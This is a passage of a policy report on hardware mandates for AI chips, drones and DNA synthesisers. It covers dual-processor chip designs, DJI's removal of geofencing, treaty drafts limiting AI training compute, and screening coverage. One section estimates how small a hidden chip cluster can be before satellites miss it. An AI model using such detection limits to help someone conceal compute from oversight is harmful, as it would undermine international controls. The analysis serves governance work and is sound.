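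If the blocs cannot work together that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every decision would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. If an American backdoor approved a forbidden training run, the Chinese processor would still reject it, and a Chinese backdoor would fail the same way. The part that compares the outputs would need protection too, perhaps from several nested enclosures made by different blocs. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the two makers were not colluding.

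Duplicating the security parts raises their cost, which Aarne and Petrie illustrate with an increase from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip. For a $40,000 accelerator, about the price of Nvidia's B300, the security would cost $4,000 instead of $2,000. A million accelerators would cost an extra $2 billion, which is only 5% of their total price.

In another arrangement, the Chinese and American blocs would each make the enclosures for the other's chips, and each would want the enclosures it made to be as hard to open as possible. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw there might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

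The design with two processors has a similar weakness. Either bloc can block an action by making its processor withhold approval, although neither can secretly permit one. A hidden timer in the Chinese processor could lock every American accelerator that contained it on a chosen date. The Chinese regulator complained about this kind of remote shutdown, but under this design both sides would be capable of it. If a third processor from a neutral country were added and any two could approve an action, no single maker could block it, but two makers could overrule the third.

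These designs could convince a suspicious government that a device enforces an agreed rule. Governments would still have to agree on the rule and on who may change it, and let inspectors check that factories install the approved parts. Enclosures also have no effect on chips made without them, so if China did not want to join, it could keep producing ordinary Ascend chips.

### Security concern or industrial policy?

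China's caution is reasonable on security grounds, because US legislators have proposed tracking the chips it imports. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the United States acted on similar fears when it effectively blacklisted Chinese telecommunications companies. Tang and Tran warn that each new monitoring condition makes a country more worried about espionage and more eager to have its own computing power.

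The same policies also help Chinese companies. The Cato Institute argues that both governments' restrictions have less to do with cybersecurity than with protecting domestic industry. In *China's Technology Protectionism and Its Non-negotiable Rationales*, Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama think neither cybersecurity nor protectionism fully explains China's restrictions, which also serve to maintain public order and postpone difficult reforms. SemiAnalysis suspected in 2025 that China was pretending not to want the H20 to get access to a better chip.

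The import rules of 2026 fit industrial policy better than security concerns. Officials admitted H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and steered companies towards domestic chips for running models. They would hardly have let leading AI companies use American chips for their most valuable training runs if they were convinced that the chips contained backdoors. Security may still explain why they limited the number of H200s, since a remote shutdown would do less damage to a country that used few foreign chips.

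The two motives would lead to different responses to a hardware mandate. A government worried mainly about backdoors might accept a joint design after a thorough review, much as China accepted TPM 2.0 once it could accommodate Chinese algorithms. A government trying to build an industry would want Chinese companies to make the parts. The two-processor design would partly satisfy both motives, since Chinese companies would supply half of the guarantee processors, but they would not get the much larger business of making the accelerators.

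## Drones from a dominant foreign supplier

The United States depends on Chinese drones much as China depends on American chips. DJI, based in Shenzhen, makes most of the small drones that Americans fly. For more than a decade, its drones also had a limit that stopped them from flying in certain places, like the one a hardware mandate would require. No law obliged DJI to include this limit, and in January 2025 it replaced the limit with a warning.

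### DJI's share of the market

ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drones for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), counts drones by using sensors to pick up their identification signals. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* quotes ASSURE's 2025 annual report, which found that DJI had made more than 96% of the drones detected. The American company Skydio made just over 1%, and all other manufacturers, including the Chinese companies Autel and XAG, together made less than 2.4%.

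Estimates based on sales are lower. ASSURE's *sUAS Traffic Analysis*, an earlier project, put DJI's share at about 76% of units sold, and DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, gives a range of 76% to 90%. The sensors miss drones that do not broadcast, so 96% may be too high. But even at 76%, DJI's design decisions affect about three of every four new drones.

### How geofencing worked

DJI introduced its geofencing system in 2013. The drone found its position by GPS and compared it with a stored map of restricted zones, such as airports, prisons and government buildings. It would not take off inside a zone or fly into one. Fortune (2015) reported that DJI was working to add the FAA's temporary restrictions, such as those around stadiums during events.

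An operator with a good reason to fly in a restricted zone could apply to DJI, whose staff reviewed the request and issued an unlocking licence. This resembles the approval that a certified DNA synthesiser would need before making a sequence. However, DJI also drew the map of restricted zones and wrote the software, so the system depended entirely on the manufacturer.

This arrangement sometimes kept a drone on the ground after the government had approved its flight. The FAA's automated service can approve flights near airports immediately, but operators still had to wait for DJI's manual review. DJI's airport zones also followed an international standard that did not always match the FAA's maps. A hardware mandate could avoid both problems if devices accepted the regulator's signature directly, as in Srimokla and Petrie's synthesiser design.

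Geofencing did not keep every drone out of restricted airspace. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) reports that sensors detected two DJI drones in airspace over Indianapolis that the FAA had closed for a VIP visit on 24 July 2024. The researchers suspected that one belonged to the police, but the other was in a poor position to watch the protected site. Either drone may have had permission to fly there.

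### From refusal to warning

DJI stopped blocking flights in no-fly zones one group of countries at a time. It started in January 2024 with Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France, and added Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June. DJI (2025) then announced that the change would reach the United States on 13 January and the remaining EU countries the same month. In the United States, a software update replaced DJI's own map with FAA data and turned no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones". Pilots now get an alert and decide for themselves whether to continue, even near airports, power plants and the White House (heise online, *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*).

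DJI said that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and that its own reviews had delayed commercial pilots and emergency services. In a second statement, it denied any political motive and said that Europe had seen "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures. It also said geofencing had always been an educational tool, which is hard to reconcile with a system that kept drones on the ground until DJI issued a licence. DJI's better argument is that regulators had more than ten years to make geofencing compulsory and chose not to.

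Critics thought many pilots would ignore the warnings. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) noted that an unauthorised DJI drone had just collided with a firefighting aircraft, though one collision is weak evidence about an update that had barely reached users. ASSURE's researchers predicted more flights into protected airspace, because there were so many DJI drones and some pilots already flew over prisons and military sites. Warwick's *Study Highlights Drone Remote ID Limitations*, in Aviation Week, also called the change a safety concern given DJI's dominance.

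ASSURE had finished collecting data before it made its prediction, so it could not test the prediction. Its next report covers November 2024 to December 2025, according to ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, and found that 58% of drone operations were above the altitude limits on the FAA's maps. Some of those flights may have had permission, and the figure alone does not show whether the end of geofencing contributed.

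Whatever its effect on safety, DJI's removal of the lock shows how little control a state has over a limit that a foreign manufacturer provides voluntarily. DJI needed no government's consent, and a single update could reach most of the drones in the country. A mandate would have to require manufacturers to keep the lock, and it would be more secure if devices rejected any change to the lock that lacked the regulator's signature.

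### Remote ID

The United States instead requires most drones to broadcast an identifying signal called Remote ID, under an FAA rule published in January 2021. The agency compares the signal to a digital licence plate. It contains an identification number, the time, and the drone's position, altitude and speed. It also gives the position of the pilot's control station if the manufacturer built in the equipment, or the take-off point if the owner added a separate module. Owners with neither type of equipment may fly only in areas approved by the FAA.

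The signal travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive it, but only the FAA and authorised officials can match the number to an owner. The FAA had also proposed requiring drones to send the information over the internet, but dropped this after public opposition and technical difficulties. A receiver therefore has to be within about ten miles of the drone at most, and ASSURE found no single national network of receivers, so a drone can comply fully even when no one receives its signal.

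Remote ID also does not stop a flight. In Terre Haute, Indiana, ASSURE's sensors recorded a drone that took off from a fast-food restaurant and flew over a federal prison and then the county jail. If the pilot had no permission, the signal could help the police find them, but a drone carrying drugs or a weapon would already have reached the prison.

### Who complies?

Manufacturers had to build Remote ID into new drones from September 2022, and operators had to comply from September 2023, although the FAA allowed leniency until March 2024. By April 2025, owners had listed Remote ID equipment on 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones. These figures are only a rough guide to compliance because they rely on owners' declarations and exclude unregistered drones.

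Rupprecht Law, an American law firm, examined registered aircraft from DJI, Talos, EA Vision and XAG and found that 4,612 of them, or 62%, appeared not to comply. These figures imply a total of about 7,500 aircraft, a tiny part of the American fleet, so the 62% cannot represent DJI's ordinary customers. The firm also complains that manufacturers that follow the rule have higher costs than competitors that ignore it, which is free-riding between companies inside a participating state.

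ASSURE's sensors detected so many of DJI's popular models that those models must broadcast Remote ID. DJI thus sold drones with the identification equipment that American law required, but withdrew a voluntary limit. As with the EU's charger rule, a foreign manufacturer changed its devices to meet a large market's requirements, but Remote ID does not restrict where customers can fly.

### Can the police use the signal?

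The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Drones* (June 2024) that local police knew little about Remote ID and had received no guidance from the FAA on using it. To identify a drone's owner, an officer had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also worked on drug smuggling. The agents typically replied within 48 hours, but ASSURE found that most drone flights last less than 35 minutes. All seven police agencies that GAO asked said relying on these agents would cause significant delays.

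According to GAO, the FAA has since built a database interface for authorised users and demonstrated a lookup tool to police at a conference in March 2026. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish its own app by the end of August 2025, but GAO still lists the related recommendation as open. The Justice Department chose not to join the arrangement and has no direct access to the FAA's drone data.

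Penalties are rare. FAA (2026) announced 18 fines, from $1,771 to $36,770, for violations between 2023 and 2025, and said it had suspended or revoked eight pilots' licences in 2025. The FAA had more than 800,000 commercial and recreational drone registrations in November 2025. DroneXL (2026) reports that none of the people the FAA fined held a commercial drone certificate or had registered their drone as required. Police cannot use an identification number to trace an owner who never registered, but if they are close enough, they could still use the signal to find the pilot.

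The FAA used to deal with many offenders informally, often through education, according to AAAE's *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions*. Since early 2026 its policy has required legal action when a flight endangers the public, enters restricted airspace or helps someone commit another crime. The agency has also started a faster procedure that offers reduced penalties to some first-time offenders. The FAA says they must admit liability and give up their right to appeal.

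### Restrictions on new foreign drones

On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of security risks. New models on the list cannot get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. FCC (2025) justified the decision by citing threats from criminals, terrorists and hostile foreign actors, but it also promised to "unleash American drone dominance". The decision has both security and industrial policy aims, as do China's restrictions on Nvidia chips.

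The FCC has since made exceptions. In January 2026 it exempted drones on the Pentagon's "Blue UAS" list of approved models until 1 January 2027, according to Inside Global Tech (2026). In June it lifted the restriction on very cheap toy drones, according to Werner's *FCC No Longer Fears Chinese Toys, Lifts Ban On Super-Cheap Drones* (2026). In July, ChinaTechNews' *FCC Considers Ban on Military-Grade Drones* (2026) reported that the commission wanted to extend its exemptions for non-Chinese models until January 2028. DJI does not qualify for the exemptions that had been announced when it sued, according to Commercial UAV News.

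That lawsuit is before a federal appeals court in California. In its February petition, DJI (2026) argued that the FCC had exceeded its legal authority, ignored required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects property and the right to due process. The company also asked the FCC to reconsider. In April, DJI was still opposing a motion to dismiss the case (*Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

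DJI had more success in a separate case about the Pentagon's list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military. On 14 August an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider DJI's place on that list, because the judge had relied only on unclassified evidence (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). The ruling left the FCC's restrictions in force (McNabb, 2026).

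### Drones already owned or on sale

Americans may keep flying the foreign drones they own, and shops may generally keep importing and selling models that the FCC had already authorised (Mayer Brown, *Foreign-Produced UAS and Critical Components Added to FCC’s Covered List*, 2026). In July 2026 the FCC proposed ending imports and marketing of previously authorised drones from nine companies, including XAG, though owners could still fly theirs (sUAS News, *Rupprecht Law*, 2026). Another proposal that month would cover foreign drones with features the FCC considers "military-grade", such as laser scanners, and could affect thermal cameras and the swarms used in light shows (Tom's Hardware, *FCC moves to ban LiDAR-equipped foreign drones from US*).

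The restrictions will therefore change the American fleet only as people replace their drones. This might happen fairly quickly, since ASSURE's earlier project found that many owners stop flying a drone after three or four months. But a drone left in a cupboard may still work years later. The American DNA screening policy leaves the same gap for old synthesisers.

Little independent evidence is available yet about the effect on prices. Older DJI models remain on sale, which should delay any shortage, but buyers will increasingly be unable to get newer ones. American manufacturers would struggle to make up the shortfall quickly. Judging by ASSURE's counts, Skydio would need roughly ten times as many drones in use to replace a tenth of DJI's. A government that banned uncertified devices from a dominant supplier would similarly have to choose between tolerating old equipment and leaving many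 users without any.

The FCC's restrictions depend mainly on where a drone was made and hardly at all on what it can do. A new DJI model could not get authorisation even with strict geofencing, which an American model would not need. The restrictions also weaken the government's influence over DJI. If Congress now made geofencing compulsory, DJI would have little commercial reason to add it to new models that it cannot sell in the United States. Restoring it on the drones Americans already own would require a software update, probably from DJI.

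## How proposed AI hardware agreements would treat countries outside them

No agreement yet limits AI hardware worldwide, but researchers have drafted several that differ in what a country outside them could still buy, rent or build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, contains a full treaty text of 15 articles. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until someone can do so safely. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

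*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a limit 1,000 times higher in its chapter *How to not build AGI*. Aarne and Petrie compare ways of using certified chips to uphold whatever rules states agree on, without choosing a limit themselves.

The proposals by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues would both start with the United States and China and then extend to other countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and left everyone else free, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Aguirre similarly warns that a developer can usually avoid a local ban by moving.

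### What an outsider could buy

Article V of the draft treaty would give each member 120 days to move its AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. The rule would cover any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A technical body would then have to approve every transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad.

Under Article VI, the technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips to members and refuse sales to outsiders. It would also normally deny outsiders chipmaking equipment. Members could buy this equipment only if the United States and China both agreed, because a state might join, build factories and then leave. Sellers would also need authorisation to supply outsiders with other fairly modern chips, including ordinary phone processors.

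Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, only countries that join may own or make AI chips. The draft is harsher on non-members than the Montreal Protocol because it has no general exemption for those that comply with its rules. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest a special arrangement for Taiwan, which already accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

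Aguirre's plan, in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, also combines reward and exclusion. The United States would first ask companies to pause the largest training runs and warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not do the same. That warning might influence China, which would face a renewed race if the pause ended, but the United States would hardly end it because of one small country.

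The United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip factories would then create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would restrict exports of high-end hardware to non-members, while countries that joined could get technical help managing their AI systems. Members would also require their chipmakers to build controls into their chips. A cluster with the capacity of about 1,000 H100s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, and would later report its use directly to the agency.

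Both plans depend on outsiders having nowhere else to buy chips. If China joined, the agreement would cover both Nvidia and Huawei, leaving outsiders few other suppliers. If China stayed out, members would be in much the same position as the United States since 2022, unable to control Huawei's production.

### Renting chips in a member state

Under the draft treaty, outsiders could still rent chips in a member's data centre. Inspectors would already be monitoring those chips, so foreign customers, like everyone else, could use them only for permitted work. The American rule of November 2026 instead limits who may rent chips.

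Scher and colleagues mention two stricter options in their notes. Members could ban outsiders from renting chips, or even from using members' AI models over the internet. Either ban would increase the pressure to join, but it could give outsiders more reason to build their own data centres, where no inspector would see what they were doing.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Aarne and Petrie also consider an arrangement in which members sell outsiders chips fitted with guarantee processors. They call this a targeted deployment because only chips of particular concern get the extra hardware. These might be chips bound for a country with a smuggling problem, or those in data centres that train the most powerful models. A comprehensive deployment would cover all new AI chips for data centres.

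The hardware could be built for either verification or enforcement. A verification chip lets its owner run anything but can produce trustworthy evidence of what the owner ran. Only an enforcement chip is fully a proof-checking device, because it blocks forbidden work.

Verification would let countries outside an agreement buy chips without joining, on condition that they proved how they used them. Members could stop further sales if the proofs stopped. But Aarne and Petrie concede that the actors most likely to misuse chips are the least likely to respond to such pressure. A government could also put some chips in a secret data centre and blame smugglers for their disappearance.

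Enforcement built into a chip could still work after the chip was stolen. It could block a large training run, or disable the chip when its operating licence ran out. However, it usually cannot detect whether someone will use the chip's output to harm others. For example, a search for flaws in a computer system looks much the same whether the person wants to repair the system or attack it.

Targeted enforcement does little to restrain a developer who can move the work to unlocked chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore accept that most real policy goals need some assurance that all relevant actors follow the rules. Comprehensive deployment comes closer to providing that assurance, but governments would still have to deal with the unlocked chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by a recall to fit guarantee processors to as many of these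 chips as possible.

The proposed agreements would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, since a company or state that bought enough of them for a large cluster would attract attention. If rival blocs agreed on a chip design they both trusted, a country with its own chip factories could still go back to making unlocked chips, but other states would have time to react while production increased. Aarne and Petrie also suggest spreading the supply chain across several countries so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone.

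### Force against states that refuse

Article XII of the draft treaty would let members act against any state that tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. A member with credible evidence could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or destroy them in a military attack. Except in an emergency, members would first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They would also promise not to retaliate against another member for a proportionate attack.

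A state that never signed the agreement would have made no promise not to retaliate if attacked, and might well do so. It would also have little protection against misuse of the power to attack, because only members could file a complaint. Complaints would go to an executive council that would at first consist of the United States and China and act only by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against its own attack.

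To leave the treaty, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it later if it began a forbidden project.

Scher and colleagues want these powers because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with 191 parties, did not stop every country outside it from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left before its first nuclear test. Sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons. As precedents for force, Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, though they acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can take such measures, not that the measures will work. The threat of force would probably be least credible against an outsider that already had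 nuclear weapons.

### Finding hidden chips

Before they can act, members have to know that a forbidden data centre exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, published by the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the enforcement of an AI hardware agreement into three problems:

- preventing escape from control, so that nobody uses a monitored data centre for forbidden work
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that every new chip goes to a monitored data centre
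- detecting hidden capacity, so that existing chips outside the system come under control

They think the first two are manageable. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt chip production at the handful of companies that dominate it. These remedies require control of the data centre or factory, which the agreement's members would not have in a hostile country outside it.

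Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals under these three headings. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has measures under all three. Aguirre's plan has no measures for finding hidden chips. It does include export controls, but Koopmanschap and Barten overlook them. They also list restrictions on outsiders' access to cloud computing as part of the treaty, although Scher and colleagues only mention this as an option. Aarne and Petrie's proposal, which is not among the eight, would rely partly on intelligence agencies to find secret data centres.

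Detection fails first because a small data centre looks like many other buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

One test of satellite images supports a detection limit near 10 megawatts. The software recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Other methods might find smaller sites, but monitoring electricity use requires help from the local power company, and surveillance aircraft need access to the country's airspace. A hostile country outside the agreement would probably refuse both. The draft treaty gives inspectors access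 to suspected sites within 24 hours, but only in member states.

Public knowledge of who owns AI chips and where they are is incomplete. According to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the data centres housing only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. The search covered only large sites with good public evidence, so intelligence agencies could presumably find many more. However, the Megaspeed case illustrates that knowing who owns the chips is not enough.

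Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million. They treat that remainder as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. They could not rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that secret methods may do better. They consider only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, and do not discuss what should happen after someone detects a violation. For states outside an agreement, these omissions are at least as important as the satellite limit, because members might find an illegal data centre and still have no lawful or safe way to close it.

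### How much hidden hardware is too much?

The limit on training determines how serious this blind spot is. The first column of times below uses estimates by Scher and colleagues, who assume the chips run at half their maximum speed. The second column multiplies those times by 1,000 to match Aguirre's higher limit.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
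|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years |

Satellites would probably miss a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which could exceed the draft treaty's limit in less than two weeks but would need decades to reach Aguirre's. The higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce against an outsider, but it also permits far more powerful models. Article V gives members 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100s, but Scher and colleagues, who are aware of the difficulty, allow two years for finding the smallest ones.

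Detection will also get harder as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. Their proposed treaty would restrict the research behind these improvements, but researchers in countries outside the treaty could continue it.

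Aarne and Petrie tolerate small stocks of unregistered chips, partly because better methods also help the developers with the most chips. They expect these developers to stay ahead and say they could use their stronger AI to defend against weaker systems. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

Their position is more convincing if one hidden model could cause a catastrophe before anyone responded. Aarne and Petrie also assume that small groups would rarely get hold of powerful models, because certified hardware would protect those models from theft. But companies have already published many strong models for anyone to download, and Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can take them back.

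### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments have agreed to nothing close to these proposals. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). These separate accounts fall short of the joint declaration by the two heads of state that Scher and colleagues imagine as the first stage towards their treaty.

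Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that countries must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and make human control of AI central to it. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Britain wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

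Neither the statements from Shenzhen nor the proposed compact sets limits on chips or terms of trade with countries that stay outside. The G20 would be an incomplete forum for negotiating such terms. It includes the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan, Malaysia or Singapore, which are all important to the trade in AI chips.

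## What protection remains when uncertified hardware sits abroad

Governments have not agreed how to deal with AI hardware, drones or DNA synthesisers in countries that reject controls. A state that adopted a mandate in the next few years would therefore have to live with uncertified devices abroad. Its remaining protection would depend largely on where an attacker's equipment has to be. A drone has to reach its target, but someone can make a virus in one country and carry it to another, and a hacker can attack a power station from another continent.

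### Where the decisive device has to be

The decisive device is the machine that the attacker cannot do without. Its location determines what a domestic mandate can stop:

| Harm | Where the device has to be | What a domestic mandate stops | What defences at the target add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone attack | Near the target | Attacks with certified drones | Detection and interception |
| Engineered virus | Any country with a suitable laboratory | Unapproved synthesis at home | Early detection, vaccines and hospital care |
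| Cyberattack | Anywhere with an internet connection | Attacks run on certified computers at home | Equipment that refuses unproven commands |
| Misuse of an AI model trained abroad | Any country with enough chips | Running the model on certified chips at home | Checks on what the model tries to do |

A mandate is most useful against drones, because an attacker has to bring one into the country or obtain one inside it. Some unlocked drones will still get through, but police and customs officers can look for them without help from a foreign government.

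For AI models, the protection is more one-sided. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that malicious users could not make an openly published model do anything its hardware's specification forbids. But someone abroad could run the same model on ordinary chips and use it against targets in a participating state.

### Checks at the target

A state can also put the check on the equipment that an attacker wants to control. Tegmark and Omohundro want critical infrastructure to consist of provably compliant hardware that runs proof-carrying code. In a power station, for example, the control room might send each command to a generator with a proof that the command will keep speed, temperature and voltage within set limits. A secure controller on the generator would check the proof against current readings and carry out the command only if the proof was valid. A hacker who took over the control room's computers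 could send any command, but could not produce a valid proof for one that would wreck the generator.

This kind of check works wherever the attacker's computer is and whatever hardware it contains. It also directly benefits the state that pays for it, so free-riding is less of a problem than for a rule on synthesisers.

However, the check covers only what the specification describes. Shutting down one power station may be safe for its generators, but shutting down twenty at once could black out a region, so Tegmark and Omohundro say that engineers must verify how systems work together as well as each system separately. The check also depends on accurate sensors, because a proof based on a false temperature reading guarantees nothing about the real temperature. Some attacks don't need a dangerous command. A foreign AI model could persuade an employee to transfer money, or flood social media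 with propaganda. To counter propaganda, Tegmark and Omohundro would require proof that a human runs each account, which would be a considerable burden on legitimate users.

A virus can infect people without passing through any device that could block it, so health services can only limit the damage. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University supports DNA screening but calls it one of many tools, and that she wants more money for vaccines and preparing hospitals. Both would help against any pandemic, including a natural one.

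### How companies screen DNA orders

DNA synthesis is the best example for judging partial coverage, because some companies have screened orders for about two decades while others have not. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private developers had written screening software that companies could use voluntarily.

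To screen an order, the company checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the ordered sequence with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software flags an order, staff look into whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, and the company can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

The screening software seems to be good and improving. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four programs on sequences redesigned with AI and found them effective overall, although two needed an upgrade and the field will need new methods as AI improves.

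Coverage is a bigger weakness. Members of the voluntary screening consortium handle an estimated 80% of global DNA synthesis, which leaves a fifth to other suppliers, though some of them may screen too. The 80% figure could also become less meaningful as benchtop machines spread and fewer laboratories need to order DNA.

Besides their goal that more than 80% of suppliers should screen, Monrad and colleagues set a quality target: by 2030, 90% of suppliers should recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to suppliers that screen, meeting both targets would mean that only about 72% of all suppliers screened and passed the test (0.8 × 0.9). They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. This matters for coverage because a slow or expensive check would drive honest customers to suppliers that don't screen.

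### Rules in the United States, Britain and the EU

The US policy of November 2026 requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from "Adherent Suppliers". CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, explains that these suppliers must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) to a verified screener. They must check their customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will verify the screeners, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

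That list will help honest laboratories, but it may conflict with the goal of keeping bad actors unsure about which suppliers screen. The extent of the conflict depends largely on how many companies qualify. If nearly all the large ones do, bad actors will learn little from the list about the rest, some of which may screen without having applied.

The new policy is much stricter on benchtop machines than earlier American guidance. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR in the health department, that guidance only recommended that manufacturers check sequences before synthesis and verify their customers. Under the new policy, manufacturers can sell a machine to federally funded laboratories only if the machine itself refuses to make sequences that fail screening.

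The policy may not last. NTI notes that a future administration can revise it and that NIST's work depends on available funding. According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but told the journal Science that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money.

Congress could make the rule permanent and extend it to private buyers. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a bill from senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening, audits and adversarial tests at every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers. Early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, NTI wants lawmakers to combine bipartisan bills from both chambers into a law that also covers suppliers' foreign customers.

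RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) found no requirement across the European Economic Area to screen synthetic nucleic acids, and no binding duty on laboratories to buy only from companies that screen. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would introduce screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop equipment, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

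The Biotech Act also covers drugs, investment and clinical trials, so disputes unrelated to DNA screening can delay it. In June 2026 ministers agreed on a directive that accompanies the Act, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026). But they were still split over longer monopolies for drug companies, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026).

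Britain issued guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen but does not require it. Hopkins lists Britain, New Zealand and the EU as places with initiatives parallel to the American one, and recommends aligning American rules with international standards so that they can spread more easily.

### Suppliers and machines outside these rules

The American policy already affects some foreign companies, because a supplier in any country has to qualify before it can sell to a federally funded laboratory. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would also cover sales to private American customers. Neither would apply to a foreign company that sells only in countries without a mandate, or to a benchtop machine built and used in one.

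A manufacturer that sells to American grantees will have to fit a lock but can switch it off for customers in other countries. Machines already in use remain a gap in protection, both in the United States and abroad.

### What partial coverage might be worth

RAND compared three European policies over ten years and estimated their net annual benefits at €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for a condition on EU research funding and €4.6 billion for a market-wide mandate. The American policy of November 2026 is closest to the funding condition, which produced about a quarter of the mandate's benefit in RAND's model.

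The benefit of screening grows faster than the share of suppliers that screen, because each supplier that starts screening makes those that do not harder to find. If half of all suppliers screen, a buyer who picks suppliers at random needs two attempts on average to find one that does not. At 80% the average is five attempts, and at 95% it is twenty. These averages assume that the buyer does not know which suppliers skip screening.

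RAND allowed for some attackers ordering from outside the EU and still found that a mandate would have a net benefit. Most of the gain comes from stopping casual or opportunistic misuse and from forcing determined attackers to make more attempts. RAND also found that wider adoption abroad would raise the net benefits by about 50%, which implies that the EU would get about two-thirds of that larger benefit by acting alone.

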